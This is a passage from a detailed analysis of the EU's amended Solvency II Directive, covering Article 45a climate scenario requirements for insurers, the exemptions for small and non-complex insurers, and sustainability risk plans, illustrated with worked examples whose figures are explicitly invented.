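The European Parliament and Council made their larger changes outside Article 45a. The Commission had left sustainability disclosures out of its proposal to avoid duplicating a planned law on corporate reporting, but Parliament and Council added a disclosure requirement to Article 51. Insurers must indicate in their yearly public solvency reports whether they have material exposure to climate risk and, where relevant, whether they have taken any action. Under EIOPA's opinion, the conclusion about exposure appeared only in the unpublished ORSA report. Parliament and Council also added the longer time horizons and the plans with targets to Article 44, much as Parliament's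 committee had asked.

### Guidance and law in parallel

The timeline shows how far the two processes overlapped.

| Date | Guidance | Legislation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | EIOPA consults on its draft opinion | |
| 17 December 2020 | | EIOPA advises the Commission on the Solvency II review |
| 19 March 2021 | | Commission submits its draft impact assessment for internal scrutiny |
| 19 April 2021 | EIOPA publishes its opinion | |
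| 6 July 2021 | | Commission promises to require climate scenarios |
| 22 September 2021 | | Commission proposes Article 45a |
| December 2021 | EIOPA consults on practical guidance | |
| 17 June 2022 | | Council agrees its position |
| 2 August 2022 | EIOPA publishes the practical guidance | |
| April 2023 | Earliest date for EIOPA's monitoring | |
| December 2023 | | Parliament and Council reach a provisional agreement |
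| 2024 | EIOPA carries out its monitoring exercise | Parliament approves the text in April |
| 27 November 2024 | | Parliament and Council sign the Directive |
| 8 January 2025 | | Directive appears in the Official Journal |
| 28 January 2025 | | Directive enters into force |
| 23 July 2025 | EIOPA publishes its main findings | |
| 29 January 2027 | | Deadline for transposition |
| 30 January 2027 | | New rules apply |

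EIOPA published its practical guidance almost a year after the Commission proposed the law. An insurer that used the guidance to build its first scenarios in 2022 was following a voluntary text while the Council and Parliament worked on a binding one with much the same content.

The negotiators reached their agreement before EIOPA carried out its monitoring exercise, so they could not have used the results. When EIOPA published its main findings, the Directive had been in force for almost six months. The findings could still inform how supervisors applied the law.

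There is little sign that the negotiators relied on other evidence from the guidance period either. Recitals 7 and 31, which explain the requirement, cite the Commission's promise, the difficulty of quantifying climate risk and the short horizon of the SCR. These reasons would have applied even if EIOPA had never issued an opinion, and the recitals mention neither the opinion nor how insurers had responded to it. National officials may have learned informally from their supervisors what insurers were doing, and this could have influenced the talks without appearing in the published texts.

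The legislators therefore made the scenarios compulsory without concluding either that the voluntary approach had failed or that it had proved itself. The opinion did give the Commission a detailed design to draw on, and the close match between the two texts suggests that the Commission used it. In their 2022 paper, the actuaries treated the scenarios as a joint proposal of EIOPA and the Commission.

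If the Commission had waited to make its proposal until EIOPA published its findings in July 2025, and the later stages had taken as long as they actually did, the duty would not have applied until about the end of 2030. But the findings might have improved the text. They showed how uneven materiality assessments were, and Article 45a makes the duty to analyse scenarios depend on those assessments. The Commission plans to evaluate the Directive, including the 2025 amendments, but only after the law has been adopted.

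Even without that delay, insurers have had a long time to prepare. The application date falls more than five and a half years after the Commission's promise, although *Solvency II Reform* (2026), a briefing by the law firm William Fry, describes the date as "fast approaching".

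## What does the new Article 45a require?

Article 45a will apply from 30 January 2027. *Directive (EU) 2025/2 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) inserts it directly after the article on the ORSA. The new article's five short paragraphs set out the insurer's work in order. The insurer decides whether its climate exposure is material, chooses its scenarios, analyses them and later reviews them. The last paragraph exempts small and non-complex insurers from everything except the decision on materiality.

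### Assessing materiality

Under paragraph 1, every insurer must assess whether it has "any material exposure to climate change risks" when it identifies its risks for the ORSA. Most insurers must perform an ORSA, and therefore this assessment, every year.

The insurer must also "demonstrate the materiality of its exposure" in the ORSA. This makes most sense as a duty to give evidence for the insurer's conclusion, whether or not it finds the exposure material. Read literally, the phrase would cover only insurers with material exposure, since an immaterial risk has no materiality to demonstrate. Recital 31 supports the broader reading because it calls for a materiality assessment from all insurers.

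The article contains no method for the assessment. EIOPA's *Consultation paper on Application guidance on running climate change materiality assessment* (2021), a draft of the optional guidance of 2022, offers one and mentions the proposed Article 45a. The insurer first describes its business, including its strategy and the time horizon it is considering. It then lists the possible effects of physical and transition risks on its products and balance sheet, whether or not they seem important. Finally, it judges each effect by the size of the exposure, how strongly the climate influences it, and how likely the effect is to occur.

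This order makes it harder for an insurer to dismiss a risk it has never examined. When EIOPA reviewed the ORSAs from 2019, it found that many described climate risk in generic terms without assessing how it would affect the insurer. Such a description would hardly satisfy paragraph 1.

### Choosing and analysing the scenarios

Paragraph 2 requires an insurer with a material exposure to specify at least two long-term scenarios, including one where the global temperature increase remains below 2°C and one where it is "significantly higher" than 2°C. The insurer may take them from a public source or write its own.

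Paragraph 3 requires the ORSA to contain, at regular intervals, an analysis of how these scenarios would affect "the business of the undertaking". "Business" is broader than "capital" and should include contracts the insurer has not yet sold. Otherwise, a property insurer that sells one-year policies would have almost nothing to analyse, because its current policies will expire decades before the climate in the scenario arrives. Yet EIOPA found that nearly all climate analyses in the 2019 ORSAs covered only existing business. EIOPA acknowledged in its opinion that projecting future business is difficult.

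The interval between analyses must be proportionate to the insurer's climate risks and no longer than three years. A captive that does not count as small and non-complex may still qualify to perform its ORSA only every two years. Leaving the climate scenarios out of one ORSA would then create a four-year gap, so the captive must either include them in every ORSA or perform an extra one.

Under paragraph 4, insurers must review the scenarios themselves at least every three years and update them where necessary. When they do, they must take into account "the performance of tools and principles" used in earlier scenarios. An insurer can check whether its claims came from the places its model had marked as dangerous, whether important data were missing, and whether the board used the results. It cannot check a projection for 2055 against events in 2030, and a few years of floods reveal little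 about a trend.

Paragraph 5 exempts small and non-complex insurers from paragraphs 2, 3 and 4, so they do not need scenarios. Paragraph 1 still applies to them, so they must assess whether their exposure is material. William Fry describes this as an exemption from "climate change assessment requirements", which is too broad.

### Climate duties in the neighbouring articles

Article 45 also requires insurers to consider climate change in the ORSA, whether or not their own exposure is material. Article 45(1a)(e) lists it, along with pandemics and other catastrophes that may affect insurers, among the economic and financial developments that the ORSA must now cover. Small and non-complex insurers must also do this analysis, in proportion to the scale and complexity of their activities.

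A supervisor that gives reasons can also require a larger insurer to analyse how its own activities might affect the wider economy and become a source of systemic risk. The supervisor might do this, for example, if it feared that several insurers would stop insuring the same stretch of coast at once.

Article 45a covers only long-term scenarios, but Article 44 now requires insurers to consider the short, medium and long term when they assess sustainability risks. An insurer's risk management should therefore still cover a carbon tax that may arrive in three years.

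The results of the scenario analysis remain in the ORSA. Only the statement on material exposure and any actions, which Article 51(1b)(e) requires, appears in the public solvency report. An insurer could meet this disclosure requirement in two sentences, without publishing its scenarios, its losses under them or its reasons for finding the exposure immaterial.

The statement belongs in the part of the report for market professionals. The part for policyholders need only describe the insurer's risk profile briefly, including its sustainability risks. Small and non-complex insurers may omit the climate statement in most years if they publish a full report every three years. Article 53 lets supervisors allow an insurer to withhold some information, for example to protect itself from competitors, but this does not apply to the climate statement.

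### How the law differs from the opinion

The scenarios look much like those in the opinion, but the legislators changed several of the conditions around them:

| | EIOPA's opinion (2021) | Amended directive |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | National supervisors | Member states, whose laws bind insurers |
| No material exposure | Insurer explains its conclusion | Insurer must still assess its exposure and, on the better reading, give evidence for its answer |
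| Short-term analysis | Expected alongside the long-term analysis | Not in Article 45a, but Article 44 requires short-, medium- and long-term horizons |
| Lower scenario | Below 2°C, preferably no more than 1.5°C | Below 2°C |
| Higher scenario | Above 2°C | "Significantly higher" than 2°C |
| Other pairs of temperatures | Possible if more appropriate | Possible only in addition to the required pair |
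| Meaning of "long-term" | Decades, with 80 years as an example | Undefined |
| Interval between analyses | May exceed one year; no maximum | At most three years |
| Review of scenarios | Updates as exposures, methods or data change | At least every three years, considering how earlier tools performed |
| Exemption by size | None | Small and non-complex insurers need no scenarios |
| Publication | Larger insurers encouraged to publish climate information | Public statement on material exposure and any actions |

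The three-year maximum makes the law stricter than EIOPA's opinion, which became more lenient during consultation. According to Milliman (2021), the main change between the draft and final opinions was a new section on the lower precision and frequency of long-term analyses. That section let an insurer without new material exposures postpone an update indefinitely if it could justify doing so.

The law is more lenient on the lower scenario. The Commission left the preference for 1.5°C out of its 2021 proposal, and the legislators did not restore it. The choice of temperature limit affects how hard the scenario tests an insurer's investments, because stricter limits generally require faster cuts in emissions. An insurer with many bonds from oil and steel companies could choose 1.9°C and so assume a gentler transition than at 1.5°C.

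### What the text leaves undefined

Article 45a does not define "material", "significantly higher" or "long-term", and it does not set a date for the first analysis. It also has no mandate for technical standards that would settle these points. EIOPA has given its views on some of them, but in texts about its own opinion rather than the article, so those views are only a guide to how supervisors may read it.

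The meaning of "material" has the largest practical effect, because the rest of the article depends on it. Under EIOPA's test, taken from Article 305 of the delegated regulation, a risk is in essence material if ignoring it could influence the board's decisions. Applied carelessly, this test is circular, because if a board never plans more than five years ahead, an insurer's managers might argue that no thirty-year risk could influence its decisions. The test makes more sense if it refers to what a competent board would want to know.

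After finding uneven materiality assessments in 2024, EIOPA wanted national supervisors to follow up on the differences and planned workshops where they could compare methods. It did not propose a common threshold, such as a percentage of own funds.

EIOPA's 2025 statement uses wording similar to "significantly higher" but gives no figure. A scenario of 2.1°C would be hard to defend, and one of 3°C should be safe. For a scenario between those temperatures, an insurer could argue from the purpose of the exercise and show that its two scenarios test its strategy in clearly different ways.

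EIOPA's comments on "long-term" are more detailed but not entirely consistent. The opinion suggests a horizon of decades but counts thirty years as medium-term, so a scenario to 2055 could count as either. The required temperatures also limit the choice of horizon, because warming significantly above 2°C is unlikely within five years. An insurer with a five-year horizon could meet the requirement only by applying a much hotter climate to its present business. That can be a useful stress test, but it omits the path to the hotter climate and the time the insurer would have to adapt.

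Insurers have objected to long horizons before. EIOPA's *Feedback statement "Application guidance on running climate change materiality assessment"* (2022) summarises 22 responses to the draft guidance. Several respondents said that long horizons do not match those of business plans, and some thought a scenario lasting decades would be of little use for management decisions. EIOPA maintained that climate risk needs the longer horizon and suggested that the ORSA might need a new approach. Respondents also worried that the market would treat the optional examples as binding. EIOPA answered that insurers should choose the methods that best represent their own risks. A supervisor that follows this advice will probably accept different horizons if insurers can justify them.

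The opinion gives no help with the date of the first analysis, because it sets no maximum interval. Two readings of Article 45a are possible:

- **The first ORSA after 30 January 2027.** The three-year limit applies to the gap between two analyses, so it cannot postpone the first one. Insurers have also had ample time to prepare.
- **Any ORSA up to 30 January 2030.** The article requires an analysis only "at regular intervals" of up to three years, and an insurer could count the first interval from the day the law applies.

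An insurer that analysed suitable scenarios under the opinion in 2026 might also argue that its next analysis is due in 2029. National law or a supervisor's instructions could settle this. Until then, it is safest to include the analysis in the first annual ORSA under the new rules, particularly since the materiality assessment has no three-year interval.

The first public statement could be due even earlier. Insurers must publish their solvency reports within 18 weeks of the end of the financial year. If the new content rules first apply to reports for 2026, an insurer whose year ends on 31 December would have to publish its statement by 6 May 2027, possibly months before its next ORSA. If they first apply to reports for 2027, the deadline would be 5 May 2028.

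### Should a directive contain temperatures?

The legislators made the 2°C threshold difficult to change by putting it into a directive. EIOPA can revise an opinion by itself, but changing the threshold in Article 45a would require another round of legislation and transposition, which will have taken more than five years for the present article.

The lower scenario is more likely to become outdated. In its opinion, EIOPA noted that keeping warming below 2°C would require larger annual emission cuts than in any year of the past century, including during the deepest recessions. If emissions stay high, boards may come to see the scenario as unrealistic and pay less attention to the results. If warming passes 2°C, insurers would still have to analyse a future in which it remains below that level. An insurer could have switched to a more suitable pair of temperatures under the opinion, but the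 law only allows it to add a third scenario while keeping the obsolete one.

An improbable scenario can still be useful. The lower-warming scenario tests how rapid climate policy would affect an insurer's investments and customers, and governments could tighten policy suddenly even after years of delay. It also takes little effort to keep once the insurer has built it. An outdated threshold would therefore mainly create unnecessary work and reduce the board's interest, at least until warming gets close to 2°C.

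The legislators also specified very little besides the temperatures. They did not prescribe a climate model, an emissions pathway or a table of losses, all of which researchers revise more often than policymakers revise the 2°C limit. If new research shows that 3°C of warming would cause more flooding in a region than expected, the insurer can raise its loss estimates without a change in the law, for instance at the three-year review.

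The text is brief and leaves parts of the thresholds undefined. It does not specify the baseline for the temperature increase, although the Paris Agreement, which EIOPA's opinion refers to, uses pre-industrial levels. It also does not give a year by which to measure the increase. An emissions path can lead to a range of temperatures, and the article does not specify how likely it must be that warming stays below 2°C. The word "remains" appears to rule out scenarios in which warming exceeds 2°C for some decades and then falls back.

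If the law had set no temperatures, insurers could have chosen two mild scenarios and learned little from either. The legislators could have avoided both problems by stating the purpose in the directive and leaving the temperatures to a Level 2 act, which the Commission could have updated without reopening the directive.

### A worked example, 2027 to 2030

Suppose an insurer called Estuary covers homes and small business premises. It is too large to qualify as a small and non-complex undertaking. All figures in this example are invented and in constant prices. Each year Estuary collects €300 million in premiums and makes €15 million in profit. It has own funds of €240 million and an SCR of €150 million.

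In February 2027, Estuary assesses its climate exposure. Its board has decided to treat a risk as material if it could reduce annual profit by €5 million or own funds by €12 million within thirty years. Buildings in areas that flood today account for 18% of the value Estuary insures. On a map of likely flood areas in 2055, the share is 27%, or 1.5 times today's. If flood claims, now €30 million a year, rose in proportion, they would reach €45 million and wipe out Estuary's annual profit, so the flood risk is clearly material.

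Estuary also owns €40 million of bonds from carbon-intensive companies. It assumes that a rapid transition would cut their value by 20%, or €8 million. The loss is below the threshold, so Estuary records the risk as immaterial.

Estuary does not want to depend on a favourable reading of the transitional dates. Its May 2027 solvency report states that it has material exposure to climate risk and has not yet put any actions in place.

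For its ORSA in September 2027, Estuary specifies one scenario in which warming peaks at 1.8°C and another in which it reaches 3.2°C by 2100. It estimates its results in 2055 on the assumption that it insures the same buildings at the same prices:

| € million a year (invented) | Today | 2055, lower scenario | 2055, higher scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Flood claims | 30 | 36 | 51 |
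| Reinsurance costs | 20 | 24 | 38 |
| Other claims and expenses | 235 | 235 | 235 |
| Profit or loss | 15 | 5 | −24 |

In the lower scenario, a high carbon price also causes a one-off loss of 35%, or €14 million, on the carbon-intensive bonds. Own funds would still be far above the SCR, but the loss exceeds the threshold that the same bonds fell below in February. If these bonds had been Estuary's only climate exposure, it would have found no material risk and would not have run the scenario that contradicts that finding.

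The €24 million loss in the higher scenario is not a forecast, because Estuary can change its prices every year. To break even, it would need to raise premiums by 8% on average. Customers in the 2055 flood area account for 27% of premiums, so if only they paid the increase, their premiums would have to rise by about 30%. Many might leave or go without insurance.

In 2027, the board also has to decide whether to sign a ten-year agreement to sell policies at fixed prices through a coastal bank. The agreement would bring in €30 million in premiums a year, €20 million of it from the 2055 flood area. At Estuary's usual 5% margin, the expected profit is €1.5 million a year. The managers assume that the extra flood and reinsurance costs in the table arise entirely in the flood area and grow evenly until 2055. On that assumption, the extra costs on the bank's policies would reach about €0.9 million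 a year by 2037 in the lower scenario and €3.4 million in the higher one. The agreement would still be profitable in the lower scenario but would lose nearly €2 million a year in the higher one.

The board signs the agreement only after the bank accepts yearly price changes and gives Estuary the right to stop selling in the flood area. It also decides to sell half of the carbon-intensive bonds. If Estuary had used the more generous reading of the first deadline, it could have delayed its first analysis until January 2030 and signed a fixed-price agreement in the meantime.

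In May 2028, Estuary publicly reports that its exposure is material and that it has taken action. In its 2028 and 2029 ORSAs, it reassesses materiality and refers to the 2027 analysis without repeating it, because the risks have not changed significantly.

The next analysis and the review of the scenarios are due by September 2030. Estuary finds that €27 million of the €90 million it paid in flood claims from 2027 to 2029 was for buildings outside the mapped area. Most of those buildings flooded after heavy rain, which the map did not cover. The total is close to the model's prediction, but the assumption that the extra costs would arise only in the mapped area now looks wrong. The board had relied on that assumption when it negotiated with the bank. Estuary adds heavy rain to its model and reruns both scenarios before it sets the next year's prices.

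## Which insurers are exempt?

Article 45a(5) exempts small and non-complex insurers from the climate scenarios but not from the materiality assessment. The exemption therefore makes a difference only to those with material exposure to climate risk, because the others do not need scenarios anyway.

The smallest insurers are exempt even from the materiality assessment, because Solvency II does not apply to them. The European Parliament and Council raised the limits for exclusion to €15 million in annual premiums and €50 million in technical provisions. Other conditions also apply, and member states may impose similar duties on these insurers under national law.

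### The tests in Article 29a

To count as small and non-complex, an insurer must pass every applicable test two financial years in a row. Life insurers face six tests and non-life insurers face seven. An insurer must pass all nine tests if life business makes up at least 20% of its technical provisions and non-life business at least 40% of its premiums.

| Test | Limit | Life | Non-life |
|---|---|---|---|
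| Life technical provisions | At most €1 billion | Yes | |
| Non-life premiums | At most €100 million a year | | Yes |
| Interest rate risk | Capital requirement of at most 5% of technical provisions | Yes | |
| Combined ratio (claims and expenses as a share of premiums, after reinsurance) | Three-year average below 100% | | Yes |
| Marine, aviation, transport, credit and suretyship business | At most 30% of non-life premiums | | Yes |
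| Premiums from other member states | Below €20 million or 10% of all premiums | Yes | Yes |
| Investment risk | Capital requirements of at most 20% of total investments | Yes | Yes |
| Reinsurance accepted from other insurers | At most 50% of premiums | Yes | Yes |
| SCR | Met | Yes | Yes |

EIOPA (2026) published technical specifications for these calculations in April 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *EIOPA publishes technical specification for small and non-complex undertakings and groups criteria* (2026) summarises them.

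The cross-border test is ambiguous. Premiums from abroad must be "lower than either" €20 million or 10% of the total, which could mean lower than both figures or lower than at least one. An insurer with €80 million of premiums, including €12 million from abroad, fails on the first reading and passes on the second. *Decision Tree* (2026), a flowchart of the tests by the law firm Ganado, uses the second reading.

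The reinsurance limit applies only to reinsurance that an insurer sells, not to reinsurance it buys. A specialist reinsurer cannot stay within the limit, because all of its premiums come from other insurers. Insurance Europe asked for reinsurers to be exempted from the limit, but the directive exempts only captives from it.

None of the nine tests measures exposure to climate risk. The classes of business they restrict cover aircraft, ships, goods in transit and the related liabilities, as well as credit and suretyship. Home insurance against storm and flood belongs mainly to another class, "fire and natural forces", which has no limit of its own. An insurer can therefore earn all its premiums from insuring homes on a flood plain and still pass.

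### Captives and permanent exclusions

Captives do not have to pass the cross-border and reinsurance tests. A captive that fails any of the other tests can still qualify if it meets two conditions. First, it must insure only companies in its own group, except that less than 5% of its technical provisions may come from covering people under the group's policies. Second, it must not sell or reinsure compulsory liability insurance, such as motor liability cover.

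This second route has no size limit. An energy company's captive could insure billions of euros' worth of coastal refineries and still be exempt from the scenarios. Any loss would fall mainly on the group that owns both the captive and the refineries, so there are few outside policyholders to protect.

In July 2026, someone asked EIOPA whether a captive that passes the ordinary tests must also meet the two special conditions. EIOPA's *Q&A 3626* (2026) marks the question as rejected, but under the directive the captive need not meet them, because they are an alternative for captives that fail the ordinary tests.

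Some insurers can never qualify, whatever their size:

- insurers that calculate their SCR with a full or partial internal model;
- parents of financial conglomerates or supervised insurance groups, unless the group itself counts as small and non-complex;
- parents of certain other financial firms, such as banks;
- managers of group pension funds with assets above €1 billion.

Excluding insurers that use internal models fits the purpose of the exemption, since an insurer able to build its own capital model should also be able to analyse two climate scenarios. Group parents are excluded too, but their subsidiaries are not, so a small insurer owned by a large group can still qualify.

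### How an insurer gains the status

Chambers' *Proportionality on Paper* describes the process as starting with a self-assessment. An insurer that passes the tests must then notify its supervisor under Article 29b, providing evidence that it meets the criteria and listing the lighter rules it expects to use. It also declares that it plans no strategic change over the next three years that would make it fail a test.

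The supervisor then has two months to object, or four if it receives the notification in the first six months after 30 January 2027. If it does not object in that time, the insurer gains the status automatically. The supervisor may object only because the insurer fails the criteria, would not meet its SCR without certain transitional reliefs, or holds more than 5% of the national life or non-life market, and not because of the insurer's climate exposure.

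Suppose a mutual, Valley, insures homes in one flood-prone valley. All figures are invented. Valley collects €80 million a year in premiums, all from its home country, and accepts no reinsurance. Its combined ratio is 94%. It calculates its SCR with the standard formula and comfortably meets it. For its €150 million of investments, the formula requires €24 million of capital, or 16%.

Valley passes all seven non-life tests. Its supervisor could object on grounds of market share only if the country's non-life market were smaller than €1.6 billion. Otherwise, Valley is classified as small and non-complex, even though a single flood could damage a large share of the homes it insures.

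### What else the status brings

The exemption from scenarios is one of several lighter rules for small and non-complex insurers. Besides performing its ORSA only every two years, such an insurer may review its written policies every five years instead of annually. One person may run several of its control functions, except internal audit, if any conflicts of interest are managed. In two years out of three, the part of its solvency report for market professionals may contain only figures.

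Under these rules, Valley could assess its climate exposure in 2027 and 2029, and publish its conclusion only once every three years. It would have to keep monitoring its risks between ORSAs. It would also still need a sustainability risk plan, because the directive contains no matching exemption for such plans.

Valley may also decline any of the lighter rules, so its board could still choose to run climate scenarios. But the supervisor could no longer expect them as readily as under EIOPA's 2021 opinion. A member state with severe flood risk also cannot simply extend the scenario duty to small insurers. The directive lets member states extend the balance-sheet audit to small and non-complex insurers, but requires them to let these insurers use the other lighter rules, including the exemption from climate scenarios.

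### Can a larger insurer apply for the same relief?

Under Article 29d, an insurer that fails the tests may ask its supervisor to approve some of the lighter rules, including the two-yearly ORSA, combined control functions and less frequent reports to the supervisor. Insurers may use "only" the measures that Article 29d lists, and Article 45a is not among them.

The Commission has since set the conditions for approval in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025). It had asked EIOPA (2025) for advice, where possible as a closed list of conditions for each measure. The Commission chose exhaustive lists to make refusals more predictable, although Insurance Europe had wanted the conditions that call for judgement to serve as guiding principles. According to Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation*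 (2026), the Commission published the act on 18 February 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/269. Ashurst expects it to apply from 30 January 2027 (*Solvency II Delegated Regulation*).

Under the regulation, a supervisor can approve a two-yearly ORSA for an insurer with up to €12 billion of life technical provisions or €2 billion of non-life premiums, which are respectively twelve and twenty times the limits in Article 29a. The supervisor can also approve one for a larger insurer if its risk profile is low enough. The insurer's business model must also not be complex, it must hold an appropriate margin above its SCR, and its supervisor must be satisfied with its last ORSA.

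The new articles on approval provide no way to obtain an exemption from climate scenarios. The Commission could hardly have added one, because the directive limits what larger insurers may request. Extending the exemption to them would require amending the directive.

Counsel, another invented insurer, collects €120 million a year from legal expenses and dental insurance across a whole country. Its climate exposure is slight, but it is €20 million over the size limit. It could ask to carry out its ORSA every two years, but not to be excused from the scenarios.

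Counsel can still avoid the scenarios by showing that its climate exposure is immaterial. Its analysts find that disputes over damaged property account for €2.8 million of its yearly claims. Even if more floods and storms doubled that figure, the extra cost would be below the €4 million its board treats as material. Its investments are mainly government bonds that mature within three years, and the analysts find no plausible climate loss on them above €4 million. Counsel records this reasoning in its ORSA and builds no scenarios, though its supervisor may challenge the result.

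Neither Valley nor Counsel analyses climate scenarios. Counsel must justify this on the basis of its risks, while Valley remains exempt even if it reports a material flood risk.

### Can a supervisor withdraw the exemption?

Article 29c(2) allows a supervisor with "serious concerns" about an insurer's risk profile to tell it to stop using one or more of the lighter rules. The directive's definition of these rules includes the exemption in Article 45a(5), so a supervisor can in principle require scenarios from a small insurer. It must give its reasons in writing and rely on at least one of three grounds:

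- **Capital.** The insurer no longer meets its SCR or may fail to meet it within three months.
- **Governance.** Its system of governance is not effective.
- **Change in risk.** Its risk profile has changed materially, in a way that could lead to a significant breach of the Article 29a criteria.

High climate exposure is not itself one of the three grounds, although it may contribute to one. If Valley found its flood risk material and did nothing to manage it, the supervisor could argue that its governance was ineffective. A new housing development on the flood plain might count as a material change. But if Valley has always been heavily exposed to floods, manages the risk competently and has enough capital for the coming year, the supervisor has little basis for withdrawing the exemption.

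Valley could also lose the status because of poor results. Suppose a flood in 2029 raises its combined ratio to 130%, while every other year stays at 94%. The three-year average to 2029 is then (94 + 94 + 130) ÷ 3 = 106%, which fails the test. The average for 2030 still includes the flood year, so Valley fails again. After two consecutive failures, it loses the status from 2031 and must meet the scenario requirements. The flood year drops out of the average in 2032, and Valley could apply for the status again in 2034, after passing for two years.

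In this example, the duty to analyse future floods begins two years after a flood causes heavy losses, and may last only three years. It might never have begun, because the test uses results after reinsurance. If reinsurance had kept the 2029 ratio below 112%, the average would have stayed under 100% and Valley would have remained exempt, even if its reinsurers had responded by raising their prices sharply.

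### How many insurers will qualify?

There can be no official counts until insurers begin to gain small and non-complex status in 2027. Supervisors will then have to report how many small and non-complex insurers use the lighter rules, and how many insurers use each one. EIOPA will have to give figures for each member state to the Parliament, the Council and the Commission.

Exempt insurers are likely to hold well below 15% of the market, though they could make up a large part of the total number of insurers. The insurers left out of EIOPA's 2024 monitoring exercise, probably about 1,660, together held roughly 15% of the market. Most insurers small enough to qualify are probably in this group, but some of its members will fail a test, use an internal model or not notify their supervisor.

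These averages may hide local concentrations. The 5% limit applies to each insurer's share of the national market, so several exempt mutuals could together insure most of the homes along one river. The directive lets supervisors exempt insurers from some quantitative reporting only if the exempt insurers together hold no more than 20% of the national market. It sets no such combined limit on exemptions from climate scenarios.

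### Should size decide?

The main argument for a size test is that much of the work in a scenario analysis, such as finding data and learning to use a model, costs about the same for a small insurer as for a large one. An analysis costing €150,000 (an invented figure) would take 0.05% of one year's premiums at an insurer with €300 million in premiums, about 0.2% at Valley, and almost 1% at an insurer with €16 million. Even the highest of these is bearable when spread over three years, but climate scenarios are only one of many duties under Solvency II. The cost argument is much stronger for the smallest insurers than for those near the €100 million limit.

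A size test also gives insurers more certainty. They can calculate most of the Article 29a figures from their accounts and regulatory returns, and they know within months whether they qualify. EIOPA's 2024 findings showed that the materiality assessment does not give them this certainty. The legislators also did not expect small and non-complex insurers to matter for the EU's financial stability. They gave this as a reason for exempting these insurers from the audit, and it applies equally well to scenarios.

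But Solvency II also exists to protect policyholders, and Valley's customers would suffer if it failed, whether or not the failure disrupted the wider market. In its response to EIOPA's 2024 consultation on the lighter rules, the European actuaries' association, AAE (2024), welcomed the smaller burden but insisted that the rules must not weaken policyholder protection. It also wanted the people who run these insurers to have the necessary skills and experience.

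Size is a poor guide to climate exposure. A large insurer can spread flood risk across many regions, while a local mutual may have nearly all its policies in one place. The cross-border test also makes exemption easier for insurers that stay in one country. Supervisors have good reason for this, since several insurers operating across borders have failed, but staying in one country does not reduce an insurer's exposure to a regional flood.

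Cost is also a weaker reason to exempt an insurer like Valley than the insurer's size suggests. Valley has one dominant climate risk in one small area, and a public flood map may provide much of the data it needs. A largely qualitative analysis, which EIOPA's 2021 opinion accepted from insurers new to scenario analysis, could have been a cheap alternative to a full exemption.

Any fixed limit also treats similar insurers differently. The federation Insurance Europe argued in *Increasing regulatory efficiency enhancing proportionality and streamlining reporting requirements* that insurers just above €100 million of premiums should receive the same relief as those just below. For scenario analysis, the materiality assessment already solves most of this problem for insurers like Counsel. Raising the limit would mainly exempt more insurers with material climate risks.

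The legislators could have exempted most small insurers but still required a simple scenario analysis from those that find their exposure material. That would have removed nearly all of the exemption's effect. A narrower rule could require the analysis only from small insurers with a large share of their property business in areas at high risk of flood, storm or wildfire. It would reach firms like Valley at modest cost, although someone would have to define those areas and keep the maps up to date.

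EIOPA must assess how the Article 29a criteria affect policyholder protection, financial stability and fair competition, and report to the Commission by 31 January 2030. Where appropriate, its report must consider changes to the criteria. By that deadline, an insurer on a two-year cycle may have completed only one or two ORSAs under the new rules.

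## What are sustainability risk plans, and why are their detailed standards missing?

Most insurers under Solvency II must draw up a sustainability risk plan, including Valley, the flood-prone mutual that Article 45a exempts from climate scenarios. In the plan, an insurer sets quantifiable targets for managing its financial risks from climate change and other environmental, social and governance problems. The duty applies from 30 January 2027. EIOPA drafted technical standards to define what a plan should contain, but in October 2025 the Commission postponed them until at least October 2027.

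### What Article 44 requires

The European Parliament and Council require insurers, under Article 44(2b), to develop plans with quantifiable targets and with processes to "monitor and address" their financial risks from sustainability factors over the short, medium and long term. These risks include those that arise as the EU and its member states pursue their environmental goals, particularly under the European Climate Law, which commits the EU to climate neutrality by 2050. Insurers must consider the latest reports of the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change, an independent body that advises the EU, when they set their targets. They must also monitor how they carry out the plans.

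Some insurers must also publish a climate plan under the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), the EU's law on companies' sustainability reports. That plan must be consistent with the insurer's sustainability risk plan, and the two must contain matching actions on its business model and strategy. Where relevant, the assumptions behind an insurer's other public commitments must also match those in its risk plan. For example, an insurer that promised its customers a rapid exit from coal would struggle to justify a risk plan that assumed it would hold coal companies' bonds for another twenty years.

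Article 44(2d) requires the insurer to publish its quantifiable targets every year. Under Article 44(2e), a subsidiary does not need its own plan if a parent with its head office in the EU must draw one up for the whole group, the group's plan covers the subsidiary, and the subsidiary falls within group supervision. Recital 32 adds that the group's plan should reflect all relevant aspects of the subsidiary, but the article does not include this condition.

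Small insurers have no such exemption, although a much larger insurer that belongs to a group may need no plan of its own. Small insurers can rely only on the rule that targets, processes and actions must be proportionate to the nature, scale and complexity of the insurer's sustainability risks. This rule depends more on the risks than on the insurer's size, so it helps Valley, with its concentrated flood risk, less than its size would suggest.

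Estuary, the invented insurer that ran its first scenarios in 2027, could base its plan on them. In the hotter scenario, its flood and reinsurance costs rise by €39 million a year by 2055, which turns a €15 million profit into a €24 million loss. Estuary assumed that all the extra cost would come from the 2055 flood area, which holds 27% of the value it insures. Suppose its board aims to cut that share to 20% by 2050, with milestones of 25% in 2030 and 23% in 2040, and replaces the lost business with similar policies elsewhere. The extra cost would fall to 39 × 20/27, or about €29 million, and the loss to about €14 million. To break even through location alone, Estuary would have to cut the share to about 10%, so the board can see that its target will not be enough unless it also raises prices.

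### Risk plans and transition plans

A sustainability risk plan is different from a transition plan, which describes how a company will make its business compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C and reaching climate neutrality by 2050. The CSRD requires companies within its scope to disclose their transition plans. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) originally went further by requiring very large companies to adopt one, with emission targets for 2030 and for every fifth year up to 2050.

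A transition plan is about the company's effect on the climate, and a risk plan is about how the climate and climate policy affect the company's finances. Estuary's flood target belongs in a risk plan but would not reduce emissions. An oil company's bond that matures next year adds to the emissions an insurer finances, though it may carry little transition risk. The table simplifies an example from EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on the proposal for Regulatory Technical Standards* (2024), which compares how an insurer might treat its carbon-intensive investments in three documents:

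| | Sustainability risk plan | Transition plan | ORSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Value of the investments, now and under stress | Emissions the investments finance | Effect of the stressed values on solvency |
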